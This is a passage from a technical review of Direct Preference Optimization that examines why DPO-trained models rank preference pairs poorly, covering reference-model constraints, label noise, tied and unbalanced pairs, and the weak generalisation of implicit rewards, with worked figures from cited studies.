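This is the logarithmic form of Theorem 3.1 in the same study. Perfect training adds a fixed number of nats to the reference margin, so it corrects a wrong ranking only if the reference model favours the wrong response by less than that number.

| Raters who prefer the chosen response | Largest correctable error, β = 0.1 | Largest correctable error, β = 0.5 |
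|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 0.8 nats |
| 75% | 11.0 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 90% | 22.0 nats | 4.4 nats |

In the worked pair from earlier, the reference model favoured the rejected response by 20 nats. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would rank the pair correctly only if more than 88% of raters preferred the chosen response. Where raters are closely divided, even a perfectly trained policy keeps most of the reference model's order, which is the intended effect of the KL penalty.

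Most datasets have one label per pair, which treats every preference as unanimous. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the margin gets, so unlimited training would rank every training pair correctly if no two labels conflicted. But it would also fit accidental labels, so developers normally stop when the loss on validation pairs begins to rise.

Unanimous votes are also a problem for the idealised accuracies. To avoid dividing by zero, Chen and colleagues replaced a vote of four to none with a share of about 99.9%, which allows a correction of 69 nats at β = 0.1. Four votes are weak evidence of such strong agreement. A common estimate, which adds one imaginary vote to each side, gives 83% and reduces the correction to 16 nats.

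The 99% figures for summed log-probabilities are hard to reconcile with the formula. Idealised accuracy can only fall as β rises, so the median over β values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 must be the value at β = 1. At that value, perfect training can correct an error of 1.1 nats after a three-to-one vote, or 6.9 nats after a unanimous one. The reference version of Zephyr ranks only about 42% of the pairs correctly, so for the 99% figure to hold, nearly all of its errors would have to be smaller than this. Yet summed log-probabilities routinely differ by tens of nats. The figures for per-token averages look more plausible, because per-token averages usually differ by fractions of a nat. But DPO's optimum adds the correction to the sum, not the average, so these figures don't describe that optimum either. The gap of 57 points for Zephyr is therefore probably too large, though the published table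 doesn't show by how much.

Theorem 3.1 also assumes that the policy can represent the optimal distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example in which it cannot. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single parameter controls the policy. Raising the probability of the first response relative to the third lowers that of the second. Most of the comparisons were between the first and third responses. DPO gave the three responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%, so the second response, which had the highest reward, became the least likely. A language model with billions of parameters is much less constrained, but the same weights still affect all its training pairs, so improving one margin can reduce another.

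### What happens during a training run

To find out how many wrong rankings DPO corrects in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. They fine-tuned each model on the data, then ran DPO starting from the fine-tuned model. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they tried β values from 0.01 to 10 and trained for five passes over the data. For Llama, they fixed β at 0.1 and trained for only one pass because of the compute it required. They tracked whether the reference model and the current policy ranked each of 1,000 training pairs correctly.

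At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, where training would normally stop, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed to the correct order. This result is from one seed of Pythia 2.8B, though the main pattern reportedly held for all three models. If the reference model ranked 46% of pairs correctly, fixing 10% of its errors would raise ranking accuracy by at most 5.4 points, to about 51%. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only with much more training, well after the validation loss had begun to rise.

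Reward margins grew mostly on pairs that were already in the correct order. They also grew on pairs that stayed in the wrong order, so training had some of the intended effect there too. Margins necessarily fell on pairs that went from correct to incorrect, because their log-probability margins went from positive to negative.

The σ factor in the gradient depends only on the reward margin, so a pair that the reference model misranks by 20 nats gets the same weight as one it ranks correctly by 20 nats, once both have improved by the same amount. The factor therefore cannot explain why correctly ranked pairs improved more, and the difference must come from the pairs themselves. Chen and colleagues noticed that the hardest pairs had much longer responses, and that the easiest ones generally had a chosen response that was clearly better.

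The three hardest printed pairs had losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, averaged over three seeds. A loss above 0.693 means a negative reward margin, so in at least some of the runs training had moved these pairs in the wrong direction. The VPN pair had the highest loss, and length may be the reason. Its chosen reply has roughly 200 tokens, so a fall of 0.05 nats per token would lower its log-probability by 10 nats, but would barely lower that of "You're welcome." Training can also fail on a pair with a small reference error. One pair, about putting heavy objects in a piano, started only 0.26 nats wrong and finished with an average loss of 0.86.

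These runs used one dataset and models that are now old. Chen and colleagues expected the result to hold for other datasets because the theorem does not depend on the data. But the theorem gives only the loss needed to reverse a ranking, and how often training reaches that loss has to be measured.

### Later experiments that change the reference term

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured a ranking accuracy of 55.9% on evaluation pairs. This is higher than most of the earlier figures on summed log-probabilities, but the dataset and the pairing of responses differ, so the increase does not show that newer models rank better.

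They attribute part of the problem to what they call "premature satisfaction", the fading of the gradient while the policy still ranks a pair incorrectly. Their remedy is to replace a negative reference margin with zero and leave positive ones unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - \max\{0,\, m_{\text{ref}}\})\big)$$

For the worked pair, DPO's σ factor falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the order changes. With the clipped margin, it falls only from 0.88 to 0.5, so training keeps pushing strongly until the order changes.

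With the same starting model and settings, clipping raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%. A judge model also preferred the clipped version's answers to those of ordinary DPO in 56% of comparisons. Only the loss changed, so these results are good evidence that the reference term suppresses some corrections. But about 40% of the pairs were still wrong under a loss that pushed much harder on ranking errors, so fading gradients cannot be the whole explanation. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that clipping may amplify the noise when the label is wrong and the reference model is right.

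Chen and colleagues suggest remedying this with a better reference model and fresh pairs generated from the current policy during training. Yuan and colleagues tested how much a better reference would help by comparing three versions of Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback training pairs. The stronger versions made fewer ranking errors, but even one already trained with SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. That figure may overstate the remaining errors, because SimPO trains on per-token average log-probabilities, while Yuan and colleagues compared sums. A model could rank a pair correctly by average and still be wrong by sum because the responses differ in length.

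SimPO drops the reference model from the loss. Meng and colleagues found that the policy still stayed reasonably close to its starting point, and they suggest that adhering strictly to a weak reference model may do more harm than good. They also warn that without explicit regularisation, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text gets worse.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to contradict the benefit of clipping. Building on the ranking study, it reduced the weight of pairs that the model gets wrong and beat DPO's win rates on two benchmarks by 0.7 to 6.5 points. Giving those pairs more weight made results worse than DPO's. One could conclude that correcting wrong rankings is not worth the effort.

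However, Liu and colleagues define a wrong pair by its implicit reward, while Yuan and colleagues use the reference model's log-probabilities. The worked pair improved from −20 to −12 nats, so its reward margin is positive and FocalPO treats it as correct. The clipped loss still treats it as an error because its log-probability margin is negative. FocalPO reduces the weight on pairs whose margins have worsened during training. Some of these may have bad labels, which would explain why putting more weight on them does not help. The reduction is also mild at the setting Liu and colleagues used, shrinking the update by about a fifth for a pair with a 10% modelled probability of the correct preference. The result shows that answers can improve without extra weight on every pair the implicit reward gets wrong, but it does not test whether correcting log-probability rankings would improve them.

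### Whether low ranking accuracy means that training failed

DPO's loss depends on improvement over the reference model, so a successful run can leave most wrong rankings in place. Cho shows this with a simplified loss that is zero whenever the policy's log-probability margin is at least as large as the reference model's. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the policy can meet this condition and still rank it wrongly. He adds that hardly any learning would occur when training starts from the reference model, and that the original DPO loss would also be close to zero. The second claim is mistaken because the σ factor starts at half its maximum, so DPO learns from the first step, both on pairs the reference model ranks correctly and on those it ranks wrongly. The simplified loss correctly shows that the reference term allows wrong rankings to survive, but it does not describe how DPO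 training proceeds.

Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy because users receive text sampled from the policy. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and the reference model gives the worse one seven times as often as the better one. If DPO reduces the ratio to two to one, the pair counts as a success under reward accuracy, but users still get the worse answer twice as often as the better one.

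The argument is weaker for long responses, because a good answer can be worded in a vast number of ways. A model might reply "You're welcome." 1% of the time and give detailed advice 90% of the time, spread evenly over $10^{40}$ different wordings. Any one of those detailed answers is about 88 nats less probable than the short reply. A pair that compares the two would count as a severe ranking error, although the model gives detailed advice 90 times as often. Correcting the ranking would mean making one particular wording more probable than "You're welcome.", which has little to do with giving better advice.

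Chen and colleagues also concede that a model could learn to classify preference pairs well and still write poor text. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training but later moved in opposite directions. Low ranking accuracy is therefore more serious for short answers, where the model has a substantial chance of producing each response word for word, than for the paragraphs that make up most preference datasets.

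## How noisy, tied and unbalanced pairs limit accuracy

Reward accuracy may be low because some labels are wrong, the two responses in a pair are equally good, or the data contains far more comparisons of one kind than of another. Ranking errors inherited from the reference model cannot explain low reward accuracy.

### Wrong labels and the accuracy ceiling

If a model orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly and a random share $f$ of the test labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is $a(1-f) + (1-a)f$ on average, the formula given earlier for swapped labels. Even a perfect model therefore averages $1-f$. The loss has a lower limit too, because if the wrong labels can't be identified, giving every label a probability of $1-f$ minimises the loss.

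| Share of wrong labels | Measured accuracy, $a$ = 90% | Measured accuracy, perfect model | Lowest possible mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 25% | 70% | 75% | 0.562 |
| 40% | 58% | 60% | 0.673 |

With 40% of labels wrong, the lowest possible loss is only 0.02 below the 0.693 at which every run starts. A run with 58% accuracy and a loss of 0.67 would look as if it had barely begun, although the model might have learned nearly everything the labels contain. But wrong labels alone seldom bring accuracy down to chance. For a model that is right 90% of the time to have a measured accuracy of 52%, 47.5% of the labels would have to be wrong.

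These limits apply to held-out pairs. A model can memorise wrong labels on its training pairs, so training accuracy may exceed $1-f$ while held-out accuracy stays well below it.

Random errors in the training labels shrink the reward margin DPO aims for, but the margin stays positive until half the labels are wrong. By the earlier formula, the optimal margin for a unanimous preference is 1.10 with 25% wrong labels and 0.41 with 40%. However, when each pair has only one label, an error in that label can't be averaged out. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a proof, for a simplified linear model, that a method can identify flipped labels only where the true preference is strong enough. The required strength grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

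Experiments with deliberately flipped labels show that wrong labels are hard to find. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses a variant of DPO that estimates the probability that each label is wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, the estimate averaged 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reports a similar test on HH-RLHF dialogues, using features calculated from the implicit rewards. These features differed clearly between flipped and unflipped pairs when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped, but overlapped more at 40%.

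In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, models trained with the new method on data with 10% to 30% of labels flipped produced answers that beat those of models trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. The method adjusts the weight only of pairs where the model's preference disagrees with the label. One explanation for this odd result is that the unflipped labels already contained errors. Another is that giving less weight to difficult pairs helps even when their labels are right.

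### What annotator agreement implies

Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers usually estimate the error rate from how often annotators agree. If two annotators each make mistakes independently at a rate $f$, they agree on $(1-f)^2 + f^2$ of pairs. An error rate of 25% would give 62.5% agreement, and 13% would give about 77%. Agreement also falls when annotators can declare ties or have different preferences, so low agreement does not necessarily mean a high error rate.

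*UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced the dataset of the same name, reports a check on 400 pairs, 100 of them from that dataset. Three students judged each pair as a win, a tie or a loss. Any two of them agreed on 55% to 58% of pairs, compared with 33% expected from random answers. GPT-4, the model that scored the dataset's responses, agreed with individual students 60% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another, and with their majority vote 69% of the time. But a tie against a win counts as a disagreement, so 60% agreement does not mean that 40% of the labels are wrong.

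*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that trained in-house annotators and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of the 209 pairs they both compared. They chose opposite winners on 4.5%, and on the other 25.5% one group called a tie and the other did not. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether the responses differed in quality. When both groups named a winner, they named the same one about 92% of the time.

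Agreement can be much lower on open-ended requests. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured it with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for a dataset with four annotations per pair and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs. Some of the disagreement may be due to real differences in taste. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a model that always predicts the majority choice matches a single person's label 60% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake.

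A model can also serve as the second annotator. In *PLC-DPO*, an independent reward model disagreed with the UltraFeedback label on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs. If the labels and the reward model err independently, and each less than half the time, between 0% and 22.9% of the labels are wrong. If both are equally reliable, the share is about 13%, and a model that is right 90% of the time would score about 79% against these labels. If the errors are not independent, for example because both favour long answers, the two could agree on wrong labels that the disagreement rate would miss. None of these figures comes from HH-RLHF, whose prompts and annotators differ, so they do not give its error rate.

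Collecting more votes on each test pair is a cheap way to reduce label noise. If single votes are wrong 25% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is wrong about 16% of the time. The measured accuracy of a model that is right on 90% of pairs then rises from 70% to 77.5%, with no change to the model.

### Tied pairs

Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie. If raters split evenly on a pair, the optimal policy leaves the reference model's log-probability margin unchanged. The label on such a pair is random, so accuracy on a set of ties will be near 50% whatever the model has learned. Pairs of two refusals are often ties.

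Data can also lack a learning signal across a whole dataset. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

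If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the optimal policy is the reference model. This could happen if one model wrote all the responses and the labels did not depend on their content.

To study how ties affect training, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) constructed tied pairs in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For their main analysis, the translation model BLOOMZ produced 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic metric, BLEURT, scored each version against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one labelled as chosen. The researchers then trained one model with DPO on the clear pairs alone and another on both kinds.

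They also trained two variants of DPO that give ties their own probability. One uses the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which a rater declares a tie if the difference in reward is too small to notice. Its loss pushes the reward margins of clear pairs up and those of tied pairs towards zero. At the setting they used, a tie is the most likely outcome when the reward margin is between −0.85 and 0.85, or equivalently when the Bradley-Terry probability is between 30% and 70%. These are the results on new sentences at β = 0.1, with every model's margins classified by the Rao-Kupper rule:

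| Training | Clear pairs recognised as clear | Tied pairs recognised as ties | Reward margin, clear pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Reward margin, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper variant, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

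The percentages for tied pairs are not reward accuracies. They show how often the reward margin was small enough to count as a tie.

Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the model trained only on clear pairs usually gave tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1, strongly favouring one of two translations with nearly equal metric scores. They use the word "overwhelmingly" to describe this pattern, which seems too strong at β = 0.1, where a third of the tied pairs had probabilities between 30% and 70%. That share fell to 13% at β = 1.0. Even at β = 0.1, though, the standard deviation in reward was 13.2, which corresponds to 132 nats of log-probability, so many margins must have been very large.

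Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, which supports the common practice of discarding pairs without a clear winner. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model. DPO variants that explicitly model the probability of a tie also stayed closer, but without the drop in quality. The drop therefore came from using a loss function that treats every pair as having a winner, not from the tied pairs themselves.

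For all three models, the average margin on tied pairs is small compared with its spread, which suggests a reward accuracy near 50%. Yet the typical margin is ten times as large for the model trained only on clear pairs as for the Rao-Kupper variant. When accuracy is near 50% and margins are near zero, training has hardly changed the relative probabilities of the responses. The model may have learned little, or learned to treat the pairs as ties. When the margins are large and of both signs, the model has learned to separate the responses on some basis unrelated to the labels, perhaps because the labels are arbitrary or because the model relies on the wrong feature.

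The held-out loss shows whether the reward margins are near zero or large. If all margins are near zero, the mean loss is about 0.693. If half are +5 and half are −5, accuracy is still 50% but the mean loss is 2.51. When the margins are large, having new annotators label a sample can help find the reason. If they agree with one another no more than chance, the pairs are probably ties. If they agree with one another and with the original labels, the fault is in the model.

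### Held-out accuracy in recent DPO runs

A normal DPO run on UltraFeedback reaches a held-out reward accuracy of about 71%. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B with ordinary DPO and three variants that account for preference strength or require a fixed margin. Over six random seeds, the four methods averaged between 71.15% and 72.05%. With only 5,000 training pairs, they scored between 61% and 64%. An accuracy near 50% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs is therefore well below what even a small training set can produce, and noise or ties in the dataset would not explain it.

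Their method adds a second kind of label, which records which of two preferences is stronger. The loss requires the reward margin of the stronger preference to exceed that of the weaker one. In one version, every preference appears equally often as the stronger one, while the other version matches preferences at random, so strong preferences dominate.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
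|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margins from the dataset's scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Preference strength, equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Preference strength, random matching | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The 80% result shows that the baselines had not reached the ceiling. If wrong labels were unpredictable, no more than about 20% of the test labels could be wrong. The share could be higher if the errors were predictable. UltraFeedback's labels come from AI-generated scores, so a model that learns the scorer's tendencies will also match its mistakes.

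The most accurate model had a lower win rate than the random-matching version, even though its accuracy was nearly nine points higher. Chittepu and colleagues found that the 80% model gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones, and they suggest that it fitted noise in the weak ones. The judge for these win rates was another reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and its verdicts matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of 512 prompts. However, the random-matching version also had a higher length-controlled win rate on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0 (14.2% against 12.3%).

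### Selecting pairs by implicit reward gap

Some developers train on only part of a preference dataset, and their choice of pairs can change what an accuracy figure means. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a DPO-trained model and its reference model to calculate a reward margin for every pair. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They reason that the DPO gradient is stronger when the margin is small, so the model should learn the most from these pairs.

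That argument assumes no margin is negative, but the method ranks margins by signed value, so the most negative come first. If the selecting model misorders more than 10% of the dataset, every pair it keeps has a negative margin, and wrong labels should be common among those pairs. For example, if the model is right about 90% of true preferences and 20% of labels are randomly wrong, it disagrees with 26% of labels, and about 69% of those disagreements are labelling errors.

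The method nevertheless worked well for DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 of a Tülu 3 model that started at 2.6%:

| Dataset | All pairs | Lowest 10% by reward margin | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.8% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.5% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

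A random tenth provides most of the improvement, and on Skywork it beats the full dataset. Selecting the pairs instead adds about one point. The benefit is less clear for explicit reward models. Qi and colleagues say that their subset beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but their table of reward-model results shows it ahead in 11 of 20 comparisons, and in only one of the four overall scores.

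These gains don't necessarily contradict the finding that fitting weak preferences hurts the model's answers, because a low implicit reward margin doesn't always mean a weak preference. In the runs of Chittepu and colleagues, the implicit reward margin of ordinary DPO had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the difference in UltraFeedback scores. Many low-margin pairs may therefore have a clear winner that the selecting model failed to identify, and such pairs are worth training on.

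Accuracy on a selected subset cannot be compared with the usual 71%. If the subset contains only pairs with negative margins, the model used to compute those margins has a reward accuracy of 0% on it. Another model trained on similar data may also score below 50% on the subset, even if it scores well on the full dataset.

### How pair counts can reverse a preference

DPO can learn the wrong order even from perfectly labelled data if the model has too few independent ways to adjust its probabilities. The three-response example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows how this depends on the number of comparisons. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. A single parameter θ controls the policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1.

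The implicit reward of A minus that of C is βθ, while the implicit reward of B minus that of C is −βθ. The true differences are 1 and 2, and no value of θ can make both positive. DPO must compromise, and the loss weights each comparison by how often it occurs. At β = 1, with unlimited data in the stated proportions, the results are:

| Comparisons A–C : B–C : A–B | Best θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average true reward |
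|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | −0.49 | 19%, 50%, 31% | 1.19 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |

If B–C and A–B comparisons are equally common, B becomes the least likely response once A–C comparisons are more than 3.65 times as common as either. At this ratio, the upward and downward pushes on θ balance at θ = 0. Each A–C comparison pushes θ up with a strength of 0.231, the amount by which the true preference probability of 73.1% exceeds one half. Each B–C comparison pushes it down with a strength of 0.381, and each A–B comparison pushes it down with a strength of 0.462, twice 0.231 because changing θ moves both responses. A different β changes the size of θ but not its sign.

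RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this failure. The reward model would give B the highest reward, and lowering θ would raise the average reward whatever the mix of comparisons in the original data.

Accuracy can hide the reversal. After training on the 10 : 1 : 1 mixture, the policy orders A and C correctly but misorders the other two pairs. Its reward accuracy against the true order is 83% on a test set with the same mixture, but 33% on one where all three comparisons are equally common. Calculating accuracy separately for each type of pair would show the problem in both cases.

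A large language model is far less constrained than this policy and typically trains on only tens of thousands of preference pairs, so with enough training it can usually fit each pair separately. A reversal on the training pairs is therefore less likely to come from a hard limit like the one in the example. A reversal is more plausible when training updates only a small adapter or stops early, because the most common type of comparison may then determine most of the update. Fitting the training pairs also does not determine how the model orders other responses, including reworded versions of the same answers.

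The paper also tests a correction, AuxDPO, on real models. AuxDPO gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number, added to its implicit reward. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would not affect the ideal RLHF policy. The tests covered three models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either similar pairs or UltraFeedback, and two benchmarks. AuxDPO improved ranking accuracy more than DPO did in all 12 comparisons. With Qwen3 0.6B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO reduced ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 by about 8% from its starting value, while AuxDPO raised it by about 18%.

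These results fit the theory but do not show that the reversal in the example occurs in real models. The extra numbers could also compensate for wrong labels, since they can lower the loss on a mislabelled pair without changing the policy. A more direct test would keep the responses and labels fixed, vary only how often each type of comparison occurs, and check whether the learned order changes.

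## Why the implicit reward fails on responses worded differently from the training data

A DPO model can order nearly all of its training pairs correctly and still score close to 50% on new pairs with correct labels. One reason is that the implicit reward depends on the exact tokens in a response, so what the model learns from one wording may not carry over to another with the same meaning. An explicit reward model, which scores responses with a separate output layer, often does better on new pairs after training on the same data. Comparing the two helps distinguish this problem from noisy labels, which would lower the accuracy of both.

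### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For training they used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users voted between two models' replies. They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and training set:

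| Reward | Held-out pairs, same dataset | Pairs from the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |

The implicit and explicit rewards were equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments on unfamiliar data, compared with 52% on familiar data. Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% and a maximum drop of 7% for the implicit reward. These drops measure how far it fell below the explicit reward on unfamiliar data. Both rewards lost much more accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar data, about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit one.

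Most of the fall in accuracy therefore affects both kinds of reward. Gemma 2B, trained on Arena and tested on HH-RLHF, scored 52.4% with the implicit reward and 54.2% with the explicit one. On the safety pairs of RewardBench, a test collection for reward models, the implicit reward scored 33% and the explicit one 38% after the same training. Both rewards ranked most of those pairs the wrong way round, probably because the Arena votes and the safety labels favour different behaviour. An accuracy near or below chance on a dataset the model wasn't trained on is not, by itself, evidence of a weakness specific to DPO.

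The implicit reward did better than the explicit reward in some tests. After training on Arena, Gemma 2B's implicit reward scored about one point higher on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another dataset of chat responses, and nearly four points higher on average across RewardBench.

Lin and colleagues ran two further tests, one changing only the prompts and the other only the responses. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

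The difference matters when developers use a reward to label new training pairs. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma 2B generate eight responses per prompt, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO again on those pairs. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

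### How one training step changes the reward of another response

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to the way each reward uses the same network. When a language model reads a text, it computes a hidden representation $h$, a vector of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit reward model reads the prompt and the whole response, then takes the inner product of the resulting vector with a trained weight vector $u$:

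$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

To generate text, a language model instead uses a matrix $U$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of token $v$ after a text $c$ is proportional to $e^{\langle U_v, h_c\rangle}$. The implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, so it depends on the rows of $U$ for those tokens.

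Razin and colleagues calculated how a small training step on one pair, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, changes the reward of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed and that training changes only $u$ or $U$. For the explicit reward, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

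where η is the learning rate and $g$ is the σ factor that shrinks as the pair's margin grows. The reward of the new response rises if its representation aligns better with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Individual tokens do not appear in the formula. Training on "yes" can therefore raise the reward of "certainly", provided the network represents the two answers similarly.

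For the implicit reward, the formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. Leaving out terms of order η², it is

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_w)\, \big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{w,<l}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_l)\, \big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{l,<l}} \big\rangle \Big)$$

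The representations still matter, but each inner product now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens. For a training response $v$, chosen or rejected, it is

$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = v_l] - \pi(y'_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid x', y'_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi(t \mid x', y'_{<k})\,\pi(t \mid x, v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When they are the same, ρ is always positive, but it can be negative when they differ. This is most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms. For example, making "yes" more probable takes probability away from "certainly", because the probabilities at any position add up to 1.

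For example, suppose the model answers with one word and gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "certainly" 30%, "no" 20% and "never" 10%. It then takes a small training step with "yes" as the chosen response and "no" as the rejected one. For the same prompt, the inner product is the same positive number in every term, so only the coefficients determine the direction and relative size of each change.

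| Response | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| certainly | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| never | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Training changes the rewards of "yes" and "no" as intended. But it lowers the rewards of "certainly" and "never" by exactly the same amount, so the margin between them does not change, and the model has not learned which of the two is better.

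### The theorem on unseen tokens

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues turns this observation into a general result for a simplified setting. It assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, that every training response is a single token, and that both kinds of reward are capable of ordering the whole training set correctly. Gradient descent must use a sufficiently small learning rate. The test pairs also consist of single-token responses, and none of their tokens appears as a response in the training set. Under these conditions:

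- Both rewards eventually reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs.
- The implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on the test pairs throughout training.
- After enough training, the explicit reward correctly orders at least every test pair that the maximum-margin separator orders correctly.

The maximum-margin separator is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. The guarantee for the explicit reward therefore depends on the quality of the hidden representations. If chosen and rejected answers do not differ in a consistent direction, the guarantee may cover few test pairs.

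When two single-token responses answer the same prompt, the normalising constant of their probabilities cancels, so the implicit reward margin depends only on the two tokens' rows of $U$. Training on a pair changes only the rows of its own two tokens. A token that never appears as a training response therefore keeps its initial row, and the margin between two such tokens stays at zero. These pairs score 0.5 because ties get half credit; a strict count would give 0.

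Real training is less extreme because it updates the whole network, and because long responses share many common words even when they are worded differently. Razin and colleagues also cite an earlier proof by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li that, under similar simplifications, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the same responses appear in training and testing. This suggests that the implicit reward fails more because of new responses than because of new prompts.

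### An experiment with paraphrased answers

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on the Persona dataset, in which a model is asked whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models with three random seeds each. They measured accuracy on the original responses and on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

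| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

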